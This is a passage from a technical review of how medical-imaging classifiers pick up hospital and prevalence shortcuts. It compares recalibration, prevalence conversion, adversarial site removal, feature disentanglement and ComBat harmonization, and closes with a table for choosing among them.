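SIIM-ACR is a second collection of radiographs, and the last two networks are foundation models that the researchers left unchanged. In the first row, performance improves on cases that contradict the cue but falls sharply on cases that fit it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many patients of each kind the model will be used on. In the last two rows, the correction went too far. The AUC is now higher where the drain contradicts the label, so a drain counts as evidence against pneumothorax in the corrected scores.

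The test sets had 100 images, divided equally among the four combinations of drain and disease. An AUC of 0.73 from about 25 positives and 25 negatives has a standard error of about 0.07. The published margins are smaller because they measure variation between ten training runs on the same test images.

Kina and Petersen conclude that the shortcut had damaged the network's final layer, not the features beneath it. The recovery supports this, because rescaling scores cannot create information about the lungs. Measuring AUC separately in patients with and without drains would have shown this more directly, without any correction.

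The AUC of 0.23 also overstates the model's error, because even an ideal predictor would have scored low. If the evidence follows normal curves of equal spread, the first row's original AUCs imply an AUC of about 0.82 within each group and an offset of about 3.0 between the groups. The training data justified an offset of 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. An ideal predictor would therefore have scored roughly 0.98 and 0.38, so most of the fall from 0.82 to 0.23 comes from using the training data correctly. This is a rough calculation from a small test set. It also implies that a perfect correction would bring both AUCs to 0.82, but the fitted curves reached only 0.73.

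The method requires knowing which group each new patient belongs to. The patient's hospital is known, and staff can see whether the patient has a drain. But the correction cannot be applied to a cue that nobody recorded, or to patients from a hospital that was absent from training, because no curve was fitted for that hospital.

### Supplying a new hospital's own rate

For a new hospital, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues use the same formula in the other direction:

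log-odds(local) = log-odds(model) − log-odds(training prevalence) + log-odds(local prevalence)

If a model trained at a prevalence of 10% predicts a 20% risk, correcting for prevalence raises that prediction to 60% at a hospital where prevalence is 40%. The correction assumes that, among patients with a given label, features have the same distribution at both hospitals.

The team tested the method by leaving out each centre in turn and measuring the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed rates. The error fell in 15 of 20 cases, from an average of 0.044 to 0.033. In the five cases where the local rate differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points, the error fell in four, and the average went from 0.061 to 0.037. When the team resampled the data to a resistance rate of 40%, the median error fell from 0.20 to 0.06.

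These results are somewhat optimistic. The team supplied the exact rate among the test patients, but a real hospital would have to use last year's figures. The resampling also ensured that the formula's assumption held, because it changed the rate without changing the scores within each class.

The formula also assumes that the model has a single built-in prevalence, which is untrue of a model that recognises sites. Suppose a network trained on Hospitals A and B, with a pooled prevalence of 25%, is used at Hospital C. C's images look like B's, and both hospitals have a prevalence of 10%. The network already applies B's offset to C's images, so its predictions are right. Converting them from 25% to 10% prevalence would divide the odds by 3 a second time and make every prediction too low.

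A hospital with a sample of labelled local patients doesn't have to guess. It can add one constant to every prediction's log-odds, chosen so that the average prediction equals the observed rate. With 500 patients and a prevalence of 10%, the standard error of the local log-odds is about 0.15, or roughly 15% of the odds. That is small compared with the sixfold difference between Hospitals A and B.

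### Removing the site from the features

A more radical approach is to train a network whose features are independent of the hospital. The model must then flag the same share of patients everywhere, whereas a perfect detector would flag 40% at Hospital A and 10% at Hospital B. If the hospitals are the same size, a detector that flags the same share at both must misclassify at least 15% of patients overall. A more reasonable target is to make the features independent of the hospital among patients with the same label, which a perfect detector can satisfy.

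Adversarial training pursues the stricter goal. A second classifier tries to identify the site from the network's features, and the network learns to predict the disease while making the second classifier fail:

loss = disease loss − λ × site loss

where λ sets how much the second term counts. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, replaced the disease term with a task that needs no labels, recognising two altered copies of the same radiograph. They trained on NIH and CheXpert images and then fitted a linear pneumonia classifier to the frozen features, using NIH labels only.

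Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of a linear site classifier from 98.9% to 85.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Over three runs, the average AUC on the RSNA pneumonia collection fell from 0.780 to 0.724, and its standard deviation rose from 0.020 to 0.096. The AUC on CheXpert rose from 0.731 to 0.800, but that test had only eight positives. Bouaziz and Chebouba conclude that adversarial training reduced the site information without reliably improving performance elsewhere.

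The experiment could not show the main hoped-for benefit. The pneumonia classifier was trained on one hospital's labels, so it could not have learned an offset from differences in prevalence between hospitals, and there was none to remove. The RSNA collection is also a poor stand-in for a new hospital, because its organisers drew the images from the NIH's own collection.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained on data with a strong link between cue and label. They compared adversarial training with disentanglement, which divides the features into one part for the disease and one for the cue, and penalises dependence between them. They also tested rebalancing the data by drawing extra copies of images with rare combinations of cue and label.

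These experiments used cues other than the hospital. In the CheXpert chest X-rays, the label was fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex. In retinal scans, the label was drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and the cue was an artificial filter that imitates scanner noise. The link between cue and label held in 95% of the training images but only 5% of the images in the "reversed" tests.

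| Method | Fluid, no link | Fluid, link reversed | Sex identified from disease features | Drusen, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 |
| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 |
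| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.82 |

The methods in the last four rows are forms of disentanglement, each named after the measure of dependence it penalises. Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with distance correlation. For the retinal scans, the combination did better than rebalancing alone. For fluid around the lungs, it removed nearly all the information about sex from the disease features but raised the AUC by no more than 0.01. With rebalancing alone, sex could still be predicted from the network's features 67% of the time, but the network's predictions hardly depended on sex.

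Maximum mean discrepancy probably did badly because it measures how much the distributions of two sets of features differ, rather than how much the features depend on each other. It is zero for two identical copies of the same features, even though the copies are completely dependent.

Ordinary training on the fluid data may have done little harm beyond adding an offset for sex. If a network ranks patients of the same sex with an AUC of 0.88 and its evidence is normally distributed, a fixed offset for sex chosen to give 0.46 on the reversed test also gives 0.79 on the test with no link between sex and fluid, which is what Müller and Berens observed. On this reading, rebalancing removed the offset from a network that could already recognise the fluid.

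Kina and Petersen's results also suggest that recalibration, a simple correction, can do as well as a method that changes the features. CDAN, an adversarial method, reached AUCs of 0.69 and 0.68 on the two kinds of case in CheXpert, compared with 0.73 on both after recalibration. The test sets were small, so the difference is uncertain. In the antibiotic study, GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the site with the highest loss, also brought no gain. Its median AUC at one of the four centres was 0.711, compared with 0.720 for ordinary pooling.

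### Harmonizing the features

Harmonization adjusts features that a network has already produced. ComBat, a method from genetics, estimates how much each centre shifts and rescales every feature, then reverses those changes. Carretero and colleagues applied it to the embeddings of six pathology foundation models, in the experiment where they strengthened the link between centre and label step by step.

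ComBat lowered the AUCC, the study's summary of accuracy across all strengths of the link, in 34 of 48 configurations and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. It raised the AUCC in nine of the 12 configurations for CAMELYON16, by up to 7.8 points, but lowered it in 11 of the 12 for breast cancer types, by up to 8.5. CONCH and KEEP, the two models that had been least affected by the link on breast cancer, each lost at least 4 points there with either aggregator.

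A small example shows how such a correction can backfire when centre and label go together. Suppose a feature is 1 in patients with the disease and 0 in others, and Centre A's scanner adds 0.5. Prevalence is 75% at A and 25% at B, so the averages are 1.25 and 0.25. Subtracting each centre's average gives

| | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Without the disease | −0.75 | −0.25 |

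After the correction, patients at A score 0.5 too low instead of 0.5 too high, because the correction treated the effect of having more disease as an effect of the scanner. ComBat can account for the label when it estimates the shift, but not when each centre has only one label, as at the top of Carretero and colleagues' range.

Filiot and colleagues got a more encouraging result by changing the foundation models themselves. Their additional training raised the robustness index of all ten models and also improved performance on most other tasks. The average score on a set of slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and every model improved. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and nine of the ten models improved.

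One likely reason for the difference is that their training targets scanners and stains and is not tied to any one diagnosis, so it does not have to remove information about disease along with information about the centre. The authors work for the company that developed the method, so independent tests would be useful. Their benchmarks do not link centre and label in the training data, so the results do not measure how much less a classifier built on the improved models would use a centre's prevalence.

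### Choosing among them

The table assumes that the training data include both labels at each source.

| Where the model will run | Prevalence | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the training hospitals | Stable | Keep the site as an explicit input and check calibration at each hospital |
| Only at the training hospitals | Changing | Recalibrate each hospital to a common prevalence, then add its current rate |
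| At a new hospital with some labelled cases | Any | Fit a local constant, or retrain locally if findings or labelling rules differ |
| At a new hospital that knows only its rate | Any | Train without the link, then convert predictions to the local rate |
| At sites that the model cannot identify | Unknown or varied | Balance the data or use backdoor adjustment, and rely on the ranking more than on the probabilities |

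Balancing suits large datasets with moderate differences in prevalence between sites, because it discards few useful images from them. If one hospital has very few positives, backdoor adjustment or recalibration keeps more of the data. Recalibration is the only one of these methods that works on a trained model without access to its training images.

Changing the features makes most sense when the scanner or stain interferes with detecting the disease, since adjusting for prevalence cannot fix that. If the only problem is an offset in the scores, removing it directly is a better first choice because it takes much less effort and poses less risk to the medical signal.

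If each hospital supplied only one label, as in many early COVID-19 datasets, none of these methods can separate the hospital's signal from the disease's, so the developer has to collect examples of the missing labels.
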